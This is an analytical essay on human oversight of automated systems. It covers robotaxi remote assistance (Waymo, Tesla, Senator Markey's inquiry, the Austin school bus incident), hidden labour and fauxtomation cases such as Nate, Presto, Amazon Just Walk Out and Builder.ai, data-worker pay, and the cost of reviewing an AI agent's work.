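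None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in education or the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies replace the models behind their agents every few months, so an agent's exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

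Many agents will fall outside these rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. A university's admissions agent would probably be covered, but a shop's refund agent probably wouldn't. Gardhouse et al. also consider the oversight rules a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people.

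### Who takes the blame

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the reputation of the system and the organisations behind it. Passi and Singh warn that users of agents risk being put in this position. For instance, when OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", which makes any failure look like the user's fault.

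An organisation can benefit from having a supervisor even if the supervisor prevents nothing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to mean mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, without evidence that the human has any effect. It cites the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Adding a nominal reviewer may also let an organisation avoid some protections in EU data law that cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing".

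Supervisors can still be at fault. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, argues in a passage quoted by Aquino that only human beings can be accountable for what an AI produces. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which people are accountable. An employee who approves a bad refund deserves some of the blame if they had the relevant facts on the screen, understood them and had time to refuse. If they had five seconds per request and a manager who complained about delays, the manager deserves most of the blame.

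## Remote assistants: people who help when the system is stuck

A remote assistant is a person who helps a system from a distance when it can't handle a situation alone. The assistant may tell it the colour of a traffic light or how to get around a fallen tree.

The best public record of this work comes from driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Early in 2026, seven companies with driverless vehicles gave a US senator written answers to questions about their remote staff. Companies that sell software agents rarely publish anything so detailed.

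### Advice and control

A remote assistant can give advice, which the system may follow or reject, or they can take control of the machine, for example by steering it from a desk.

The truck company Aurora lets its remote assistants advise its trucks, but not steer, brake or accelerate them. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

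Tesla also lets remote staff control its cars. According to its reply, they can change a car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says a remote driver can move a badly placed car sooner than an employee who has to travel to it.

Some help falls between advice and remote driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. To an outside observer, this looks more like control than advice, since the employee decides when the car moves and which way. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool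 only in training.

At May Mobility, assistants can approve manoeuvres that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. That makes them supervisors too.

### How a Waymo request works

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, describes the process in Waymo's letter to the senator. The car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Software assigns the request to a free assistant certified for that type of question. Simple requests include checking whether the car is empty or clean, and harder ones involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. The assistant answers and returns to a pool to wait for the next request from any car, and nobody watches a particular car between requests.

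The whole exchange takes seconds on average. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions and usually resolves the question before an answer arrives. It can also reject or delay advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Assistants also do parts of a driver's job other than steering. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a pupil, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo keeps its most senior assistants, who deal with collisions, police and towing, in the United States.

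Waymo judges assistants on correctness and handling time. Anyone who makes a mistake loses their certificate immediately and must retrain before returning to live work.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time. The company had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. About half of the assistants were in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

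That is about 43 vehicles per assistant on duty. Seventy people on shift around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or 705,600 minutes. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is about 1.8 minutes of staffed time per ride. Assistants must spend less time than this helping each ride, because Waymo gives more than 400,000 rides a week and the 1.8 minutes include time spent waiting for requests.

The ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant understates the staffing because it counts the whole fleet of 3,000, including cars that are charging or under repair. If two-thirds of the fleet were on the road, there would be about 29 active cars per assistant. Both ratios leave out the people who talk to passengers, clean the cars and fetch stranded ones. Waymo describes the assistants as a relatively small portion of the staff who support its fleet.

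These numbers don't show how often assistants intervene, because 70 people on duty could be answering many requests or few. Waymo's cars would get an answer every 5.7 miles, or nearly two per ride, if each assistant answered one request a minute, but only every 340 miles, or one for every 34 rides, if each answered one an hour.

A count of requests wouldn't show how often remote assistants intervene either, because Waymo's cars resolve most questions before anyone answers. The company could instead count answers, or only the answers that changed what a car did, and that last number might be far smaller than the number of requests.

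Waymo has grown since February. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September in California alone, or about 357,000 a week. Neither figure comes with a new count of assistants, so the current number of cars per assistant can't be calculated from them. Dividing 4,000 cars by February's 70 assistants would assume that Waymo had added no assistants in eight months.

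### When many cars need help at once

Averages are also a poor guide to the worst days. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant and wait for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. Around 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual volume and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

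Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of all the stops, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars.

The cars that waited had a human in the loop in the strict sense, because they didn't cross until somebody answered. The companies say their vehicles are safe without remote help. That can still be true, since a car that stops and waits may be safe for its passenger, but it hasn't finished the trip and could be blocking a fire engine.

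Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that companies need a way to add remote staff quickly in emergencies, and that they need more staff if their cars are cautious and readily ask for help. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests instead. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert warns staff when questions about dead traffic lights suddenly increase.

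### Senator Markey's investigation

Markey (2026), a US senator, wrote to the seven companies on 3 February. The questions included how often vehicles call on remote assistance and what share of those sessions changes a vehicle's driving plan. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often people intervene. They were more forthcoming about other things:

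| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay in the connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 milliseconds |
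| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. The drop shows that its vehicles got better at handling such obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

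Waymo argued that competitors could use the frequency of requests to infer its engineering progress. May Mobility added, fairly, that companies don't measure this frequency in a standard way, so a comparison could mislead. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly spoke of intervening around 30 times a day, whereas Waymo reported only 21 "disengagements" in over 600,000 miles during 2020. The two numbers may count different things. But companies could publish their definitions along with their numbers, as Waymo did when it released the San Francisco stops after initially claiming they were confidential.

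Koopman's work suggests a better objection, which is that companies under pressure to report fewer requests may build cars that fail to ask for help when they should. The lower rate would then look like progress even though the roads had become more dangerous. It therefore seems worth publishing the rate alongside crashes and traffic violations, so that nobody interprets it in isolation. A high rate is evidence against a claim that the cars need little human labour, but it doesn't show that they are unsafe.

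The senator's office also criticises Waymo for using staff abroad, partly because of the longer delay. The office's evidence that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous comes from research on remote driving, and it acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters much less when an assistant takes several seconds to look at the scene. The criticism about licences is stronger, because Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold local driving licences, not US ones, although the company trains them on US road rules.

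### The school bus in Austin

The clearest case of harmful advice happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

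A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same, but nobody crashed.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This car may have followed it because a car is least able to reject bad advice on the questions for which it most needs a person. A car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect, which is how Waymo's other car avoided the cyclist. But if it asks for help because it can't tell whether a bus's signals are active, it may have nothing reliable to check the answer against.

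Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection caused the error. The NTSB had already said the assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain it. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes before Waymo recalled its cars in December to update their software. The January incident happened after that recall, and the NTSB is still investigating the cause.

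### Can advice amount to driving?

The companies generally reply that the vehicle stays in charge. Waymo told a Senate hearing that its assistants' guidance is "just one additional input" to the car. Koopman answers in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many to a modern car's computer. A person can also perform part of the driving while the car stays in charge of it.

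Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, develops this into a thought experiment about a trolley that follows a fixed path through city streets. In shortened form, it goes like this:

1. A driver on board uses two pedals to stop and go at traffic lights.
2. The company moves the driver to a remote office with a video feed, and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons.
3. Software takes over the stopping and going, while the driver watches and corrects its mistakes.
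4. The software becomes reliable enough that nobody has to watch. When it can't identify the colour of a light, it stops the trolley and displays the question "Is this light green or red?" The trolley moves if the driver presses "go".
5. The company leaves the technology as it is, but renames the driver a "remote assistant" who gives advice.

In step 2, a driver who presses "go" at a red light is responsible for the crash that follows. Koopman can't find a later step at which that responsibility clearly ends, even though the company has changed the person's job title.

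One weakness of the argument is that small changes can add up to a real difference even if no single one is decisive. Between steps 3 and 4, the person stops watching the road and can no longer prevent a mistake that the software doesn't ask about. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for the whole trip. But they still know that the trolley will move if they press "go", so they can reasonably bear some responsibility for that answer.

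Koopman similarly concludes that remote staff should have a duty of care when their advice is very likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety. Koopman doesn't want them blamed for every crash, and says their role may be a partial contribution to safety. *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, which Koopman wrote with the writer Junko Yoshida, proposes six separate roles: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. The Austin assistant seems to have been a decider.

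The dispute matters for compensation because, according to Koopman, who is not a lawyer, US crash victims find it harder and more expensive to sue over a defective product than over a person's negligence. If no human was driving, they can only sue over the product. In January 2024, in a real case similar to the trolley example, a Waymo car entered an intersection on a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider lost control and fell, apparently while reacting to the car, but no injuries were reported.

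In short exchanges like these, "advice" describes how the person and the car are technically connected, but not how much depends on the person's answer.

### A home robot that a worker operates

The robotics company 1X opened orders for a home robot called NEO in October 2025. It told buyers that the robot would do some chores by itself, and that they could schedule a 1X employee to operate it remotely for chores it hadn't been trained to do. The employee would see through the robot's cameras, and the company hoped the robot would learn from these sessions.

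This is control, since the person acts through the robot. Whether it is also assistance depends on how much of the chore the person does. Suppose NEO drops a sock behind the washing machine while loading it. If an employee takes over for 20 seconds to retrieve the sock and the robot then carries on, the employee has assisted it. But if the employee loads the whole washing machine, that is substitution. The chore still took a person's time, even if the recording also helps train the robot.

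1X was open about the arrangement, unlike the sellers of some products in which people secretly did most of the work. Its buyers could therefore decide whether to accept a stranger looking around their house. Robotaxi companies can sometimes avoid this privacy problem. Motional, for example, gives its remote assistants no access to cameras or microphones inside the car.

Controlling a machine remotely also takes much more of a person's time than advising it. An employee who spends half an hour folding clothes through a robot can't help another household during that time. A Waymo assistant can answer one car within seconds and move on to the next, so 70 people can cover a fleet of thousands.

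### A customer-service agent that passes cases to staff

When a shop's AI refund agent escalates a case, an employee may assist it by answering a question about a photograph, or replace it by taking over the conversation. For a robotaxi, the nearest equivalent of a takeover is sending someone to drive it away.

Software may record both a brief answer and a full takeover as escalations, although a takeover requires much more staff time. Suppose an agent escalates 2,000 conversations a month. If staff take over all of them and spend eight minutes on each, they need about 267 hours. If 1,500 need only a one-minute answer and staff take over the other 500, they need about 92 hours. The escalation rate is the same in both cases, so a shop that wants to plan its staffing should record whether the agent or a person finished each conversation.

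The agent is also in much the same position as the car in Austin. It asked about the photograph because it couldn't judge the damage, so it probably can't tell if the employee's answer is wrong. The employee has in effect decided whether the customer gets the money, and the shop's records should show that.

Too many requests at once are harder for a refund agent to handle than for a car. After a warehouse ships a faulty batch, hundreds of customers may send photographs on the same morning. Staff would then miss the deadlines for answering Fin's questions, and Fin would hand whole conversations to the same people who were already too busy to answer a question.

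## Hidden labour: people doing work sold as automated

Hidden labour is human work that a product depends on but that its buyers, its users or the public don't see. The harm it does depends on which of these groups doesn't know about it. When an employee takes over a refund from Fin, for example, the shop knows but the customer may not.

A shop that doesn't know about the people behind a product can't plan for a day when they are unavailable. A user may give a home address to strangers, believing only software will handle it. Investors may expect costs to stay low as sales grow, even though each sale takes up somebody's time. The public can't object to working conditions it doesn't know about.

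A company can also disclose that it uses workers but hide how much they do, as Waymo does with its remote assistants. The founder of the shopping app Nate allegedly went further and hid the app's manual work from investors, users and most employees.

### Ghost work, heteromation and fauxtomation

Scholars use three overlapping terms for this kind of work, each with a different emphasis. In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri use the title phrase to mean paid tasks that keep apps and AI systems running while customers credit the software. These are often small tasks that people pick up through online platforms. They focus mainly on the workers and how companies hire and manage them.

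Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi introduced the term "heteromation" in 2014 for systems that push essential tasks onto people, often for little or no pay, while a company collects most of the value. The term covers unpaid work by a product's own users. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (2026) uses it more loosely, for any reliance of automated systems on human labour, from labelling data to helping stuck vehicles.

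The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor coined the word "fauxtomation" for supposed automation that conceals how much of the work people still do. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, says in Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* that the practice also "falsely inflates the value" of the product.

A supermarket could involve ghost work, heteromation and fauxtomation. A contractor who labels video of its shoppers for a few cents a clip does ghost work, even if the supermarket discloses that it uses labellers. A customer at the self-checkout does unpaid work for the shop, which is heteromation but not ghost work. If the shop claimed that cameras recognised the groceries while somebody abroad typed in the list, that would be fauxtomation. The best-known early example of fauxtomation is the Mechanical Turk, a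 chess-playing "machine" with room for a human player inside, which Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770. Amazon later named its platform for small online tasks after it.

### A test for substitution

To find out whether people are doing a product's job, a buyer can ask what would happen if everyone working behind it stopped tomorrow. If the product would get slightly worse over time, they are probably teaching or evaluating it. If it would slow down, they are probably assisting it, as when Waymo's cars waited for answers at San Francisco intersections where the traffic lights were out. If it would stop working, they may well be doing its job.

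A product that stops when its workers go home may only be waiting for permission. A refund agent that needs an employee to approve each payment would pay nothing without that employee, even if it had prepared every refund correctly. So the buyer should also ask what a replacement worker would have to do to get the product going again. Replacing an approver would take someone to read and click, while replacing a worker who stands in for the software would take someone to do the whole job.

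The test works best on one group of workers and one version of the product at a time, because the same company may employ both labellers and substitutes.

### Nate

Nate opened its shopping app to the public in July 2020. When a user tapped "buy" on a pair of trainers, the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the purchase. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), alleges in a civil complaint against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did this by hand. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York brought criminal charges against him at the same time, and says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that there were hundreds of contractors. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

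According to the complaint, an investor asked in February 2020 how often a human had to step in. Saniger replied that automation succeeded in 93% to 97% of cases, and in more than 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee confirmed in a message to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

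Hiding the manual work required extra labour. Engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and staff had a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they were to complete promptly. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees the data was a trade secret.

In October 2021 a tropical storm struck the Philippines, and Nate set up a call centre in Romania to deal with the backlog, according to CBS News, which cites the indictment. This was a real trial of the substitution test, because bad weather at a call centre would hardly have mattered if software had been making the purchases.

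That same autumn, Nate introduced bots, simple programs that could buy from particular websites. The SEC accepts that a significant portion of orders then went through without manual work. But Saniger had told investors that Nate's technology was far more advanced than bots, which, in the words of an early pitch, "crash every time the merchant adds a new product".

Nate raised over $42 million, and its investors lost nearly everything. A news article questioned its use of AI in June 2022, the next funding round failed, and the company closed in January 2023. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was free on a $250,000 bond, as MLex reported in *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reported that both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026 and listed a conference in the criminal case for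 5 November. The firm describes it as the first case over false AI claims to investors to move toward trial instead of settlement.

### Presto

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. The facts are better established than those about Nate because the Presto case is over, although the company settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

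In the original version of Presto's own technology, software turned the driver's speech into text and displayed it to a worker, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the driver. The system could not process an order without that worker. Presto also sold units that ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, and later tested a more advanced version of its own:

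| Version of Presto Voice | In restaurants from | Orders that a remote worker entered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hi Auto's technology | November 2021 or earlier | Unknown; people supported it "to some extent" |
| Presto's original technology | September 2022 | All |
| Presto's advanced version, on trial | June 2023 | About 70% |

Without the remote workers, Presto's original version would have completed no orders, and the advanced version would have completed about three in ten. A replacement would have had to enter the orders, so the workers' role was substitution. The speech recognition was real, but it did only the first part of the job. The original version would have scored zero on the AI Autonomy Coefficient, which measures the share of decisions an AI makes alone.

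Presto nevertheless stated in five registration documents that its product eliminated "human order taking". It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff. If workers in Manila entered all of 100 drive-through orders and restaurant employees had to step in on four, the non-intervention rate would be 96% by Presto's definition, even though software handled none of the orders alone.

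One Presto executive wrote in January 2023 that the company was quoting its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Another had warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied a lack of supervision. It isn't clear how much the restaurants knew. The figure may even have been useful to them, since it showed how often their own employees would have to help. But investors also needed to know about the workers in Manila to estimate Presto's costs.

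After learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed in November 2023 that over 70% of its orders needed human help. It corrected this a month later, saying that the figure applied only to the few restaurants with the advanced version and that most of the others needed human help with every order. The average non-intervention rate was 85%.

The SEC ordered Presto not to break the same rules again but, after considering the company's poor finances, imposed no fine. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in its shares. Mira (2025) reports in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* that a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital had bought Presto's assets in December 2024 and renamed the business Presto Phoenix. The renamed business kept selling Presto Voice.

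### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out which shopper took which item, so customers can leave without paying at a till and get a receipt later. The news site The Information, as quoted by Retail Insight Network, reported that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022. Amazon's internal target was 20 to 50. The Information also reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system.

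When Amazon announced in April 2024 that it would remove Just Walk Out from its US grocery stores, a story spread that workers in India had been watching shoppers and ringing up their purchases. Amazon said this was untrue, and that its staff label video to train the system but "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts".

That denial covers only live watching, and people can still check a recording before a receipt goes out. Dilip Kumar, one of the technology's inventors, confirmed in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, that they sometimes do. When the system's confidence falls below a threshold, a person may verify what happened. Kumar said this affected a small share of receipts but refused to give the number.

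Kumar thought 700 "sounds high", though he couldn't rule it out as a combined count. He explained that while Amazon was developing its larger stores, staff labelled a significant portion of the early transactions, but they did this after the purchases, to train the system. Both accounts could be roughly right. The reported number counts reviews, and one shopping trip might need several, so it doesn't mean that people checked 70% of sales. It also combines reviews that determined a customer's bill with those that only trained the system. Amazon has never published a breakdown of the two, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the work people did in place of the automated system.

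The test gives different results for the two groups of workers. Without the labellers, a store would keep working for a while but get worse as its shelves changed. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that new layouts and products in the grocery stores would have required significant retraining. Without the people who check receipts, customers would either wait longer or get more wrong bills. If reviewers had to settle most bills in 2022, the service would have come close to stopping without them, but the available evidence doesn't establish that they did.

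Amazon says it removed Just Walk Out from large stores because customers there wanted to see a running total, which its smart shopping carts provide. Kumar also acknowledged that the carts cost less. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores. The system is still used in over 360 locations run by other businesses, up from about 140 in April 2024. That growth suggests, though only indirectly, that not every sale still needs a lot of human work.

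### Builder.ai

The Builder.ai story is the most famous of the four and the least accurate. Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, offered to build apps with the help of an AI called Natasha. After the company went bankrupt in 2025, news sites around the world reported that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India.

The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer repeated the story, then corrected it in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, which draws on interviews with former employees. They said about 15 engineers, mostly in the UK, had built a working code generator using the GPT and Claude language models. Given a task, it planned the steps, wrote tests, generated the code and submitted it only if the tests passed. In an April 2024 demonstration it took a few minutes to run, and the video cut out the wait.

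Builder.ai separately used about 500 to 1,000 developers from outsourcing firms in countries including India, Vietnam, Romania and Ukraine to build apps for its clients, with Natasha as one of their tools. The newsletter suspects that the number 700 came from this workforce. According to the Financial Times, the claim that these developers had posed as an AI began with a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast.

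The story also has a practical problem. Customers would soon get suspicious if a chatbot took half an hour to reply because a person was writing the code. By 2024, anyone who had to imitate an AI at a believable speed would have used a language model.

These arguments are convincing about the code generator but apply less to earlier years. Former employees also told the newsletter that they feared for their careers, which gives them an interest in clearing the company's name. But even in those earlier years, Builder.ai didn't completely hide its developers. Its 2021 marketing had Natasha promise that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's app.

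Under the substitution test, the code generator would have kept running without the outsourced developers, but the service that delivered finished apps would have failed. Whether the developers' work counts as hidden labour depends on what each client thought they were buying. A client who had read about the network of geeks could expect people to be involved, but one who had seen only the demonstration might have expected software to do nearly everything.

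Accusations of accounting fraud brought Builder.ai down. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and its 2023 sales from $180 million to roughly $45 million. Its lenders seized the remaining cash. Employing human developers was an ordinary part of the business, and the story about them drew attention away from the alleged fraud.

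### People as a temporary measure

Companies often defend this kind of work as a stage of development. Designers have long tested unfinished products by having a person play the part of the machine. This lets a company find out whether anybody wants the product before spending years on it, collect training examples, and protect early customers from the software's mistakes. Raicu notes that some companies see these workers as "an interim step while the automation solution improves".

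That is a fair description if buyers know about it and the human share of the work is falling. The first condition matters more. Presto was developing its technology, and the share of orders that people entered fell from 100% to about 70% in the version on trial. But that progress doesn't excuse its claim that the product eliminated human order taking, which was false when Presto made it. Presto could have sold the same product honestly by saying that people entered every order and that it expected software to handle 30% of them by the following summer.

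An honest company can still fail the second condition. At X.ai, a start-up with an automated assistant for scheduling meetings (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI), human trainers were reviewing almost all incoming emails in 2016, according to a Bloomberg report that Scientific American cites. If reviews like these still cover nearly every email after several years, they are part of how the product works. A target like Amazon's, of 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, makes the defence credible because managers can see when they have missed it, and the defence would be more credible still if customers could see that too.

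Companies can use the phrase "human in the loop" to defend a claim of automation long after the facts have changed. According to Quinn Emanuel's account of the indictment, Saniger insisted even after the critical article of June 2022 that Nate relied on "humans-in-the-loop" only for tasks such as labelling and for completing purchases in certain "edge cases". If the charges are right, people completed nearly every purchase for most of Nate's existence.

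Cheap labour also weakens the incentive to finish the software. If a worker earns $2.20 an hour and needs four minutes to place an order, the order costs about 15 cents in wages. A company would have to automate a lot of orders before the saved wages paid for a team of engineers.

### Pay and conditions

The $2.20 is a real wage. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* reports surveys that the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, carried out in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023. They covered data workers, who label images, transcribe recordings and moderate content. Some were employees of outsourcing companies, and others found small tasks on online platforms:

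| | India | Kenya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly pay at outsourcing companies | $2.20 | $1.10 |
| Hourly pay on task platforms | $3.90 | $1.10 |
| Data workers with a science, technology, engineering or mathematics education | 55–56% | Up to 50% |

At the Kenyan rate, a 40-hour week pays $44, less than the median hourly rate of $50 in advertisements for expert AI trainers. The comparison is slightly unfair because the advertised jobs are newer and require different skills, and a dollar buys more in Nairobi than in New York. But many of the Kenyan workers also have degrees.

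Employees of outsourcing companies usually have formal contracts, while platform workers count as independent contractors. Despite their contracts, employees reported arbitrary dismissals and unexplained pay deductions, and in Kenya a job often lasted only as long as a project for one client. Over half of the Indian employees had no social security, and many employees in both countries had no paid holidays, sick leave or maternity benefits. Employees averaged more than 40 hours a week, often on rotating shifts that included nights.

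Content moderators have the worst conditions. Some had to process items at a rate of one every 50 seconds, many of them violent, and moderators in Kenya have reported chronic insomnia and panic attacks. Confidentiality agreements can also restrict them to doctors approved by the company. A worker who enters hamburger orders has a much less distressing job, so these findings don't apply to everyone behind an AI product.

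The surveys are more than three years old, and they cover people who prepare and check data rather than people who operate products live. The SEC's order on Presto and its complaint about Nate describe investors' losses at length but don't mention what the people entering the orders earned. Both cases are about deceiving investors, so a company could comply with the same rules by disclosing that people do the work, without paying them any more.

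### Exploitation or a better job than the alternatives?

Critics call this exploitation because companies take advantage of workers who have few other options. Clients can move a contract to another country if wages rise, the workers rarely know whose product they are supporting, and confidentiality agreements make it harder for them to complain. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* adds that the work wastes the abilities of educated people. It proposes that AI companies disclose where their training data comes from and submit to independent audits of working conditions, similar to what a "fair trade" label requires of coffee growers and their buyers.

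Some workers do prefer these jobs to their alternatives. Gray and Suri interviewed people in India and the United States who valued on-demand work because they could fit it around childcare and choose their own tasks, although they also spent unpaid hours looking for tasks. The American data workers in the union report on ghost workers also appreciated the flexibility. Pay may be another reason. In the ILO figures, platform work in India paid 77% more per hour than a job at an outsourcing company, so a person might reasonably give up a contract that offered little security anyway.

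This evidence contradicts the claim that the jobs make all these workers worse off, but it doesn't show that the workers aren't exploited. A deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair if one of them has no power to negotiate. An engineering graduate in Nairobi may choose to label images for $1.10 an hour because the other jobs on offer are worse. That is a good reason not to abolish the job, but the client may still be able to afford to pay $2.

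The preference is also for the job as a whole, and some of its conditions are much harder to defend than others. Low pay may reflect local wages. A rule that keeps a traumatised moderator from seeing an independent doctor has no obvious benefit for the worker, and a client could drop it without moving the job or raising the price much. Secrecy towards customers is similar. Nate's contractors could have placed the same orders for the same pay if Nate had told users that a person would do their shopping, though the company would have found it much harder to raise $42 million.

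## What human oversight costs

The developer bills the deployer for running an agent, but the cost of the people around the agent is harder to see. One department may pay for reviewers' time and another for the time spent fixing a bad refund, while an error that nobody notices may never show up as a cost of the agent. To find out whether an agent saves money, the deployer has to add up all these costs for one finished task.

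### The cost of one finished task

The cost has five parts:

cost per finished task = running the agent + (share of outputs reviewed × cost of a review) + (share of tasks redone × cost of redoing one) + (share of tasks with an undetected error × average loss from one) + (setup and training ÷ number of tasks)

Suppose a person does a task for $20 and a company is considering an agent for it. All the figures in this example are illustrative:

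| Part | Assumption | Cost per task over 20,000 tasks | Cost per task over 5,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running the agent | $0.50 per task | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Review | Five minutes on every output, at $48 an hour | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Redoing failures | A person redoes one task in five for $20 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Undetected errors | 1% of tasks, at an average loss of $200 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
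| Setup and training | $60,000 in all | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| Total | | $13.50 | $22.50 |

The two options cost the same at about 6,300 tasks, so the agent would save the company money if it had 20,000 tasks but lose money if it had only 5,000. Running the agent makes up less than 4% of the $13.50 cost per task, so the company would save only 25 cents per task if the developer halved its prices. Halving the review time would save $2 per task, provided the reviewers still caught as many errors.

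The person actually costs more than $20 per task, because people make mistakes too. If 2% of the person's tasks contained an error that cost $200, the cost would be $24 per task, and the agent would be cheaper even over 5,000 tasks. A colleague may also spend time checking the person's work, which would raise the cost further.

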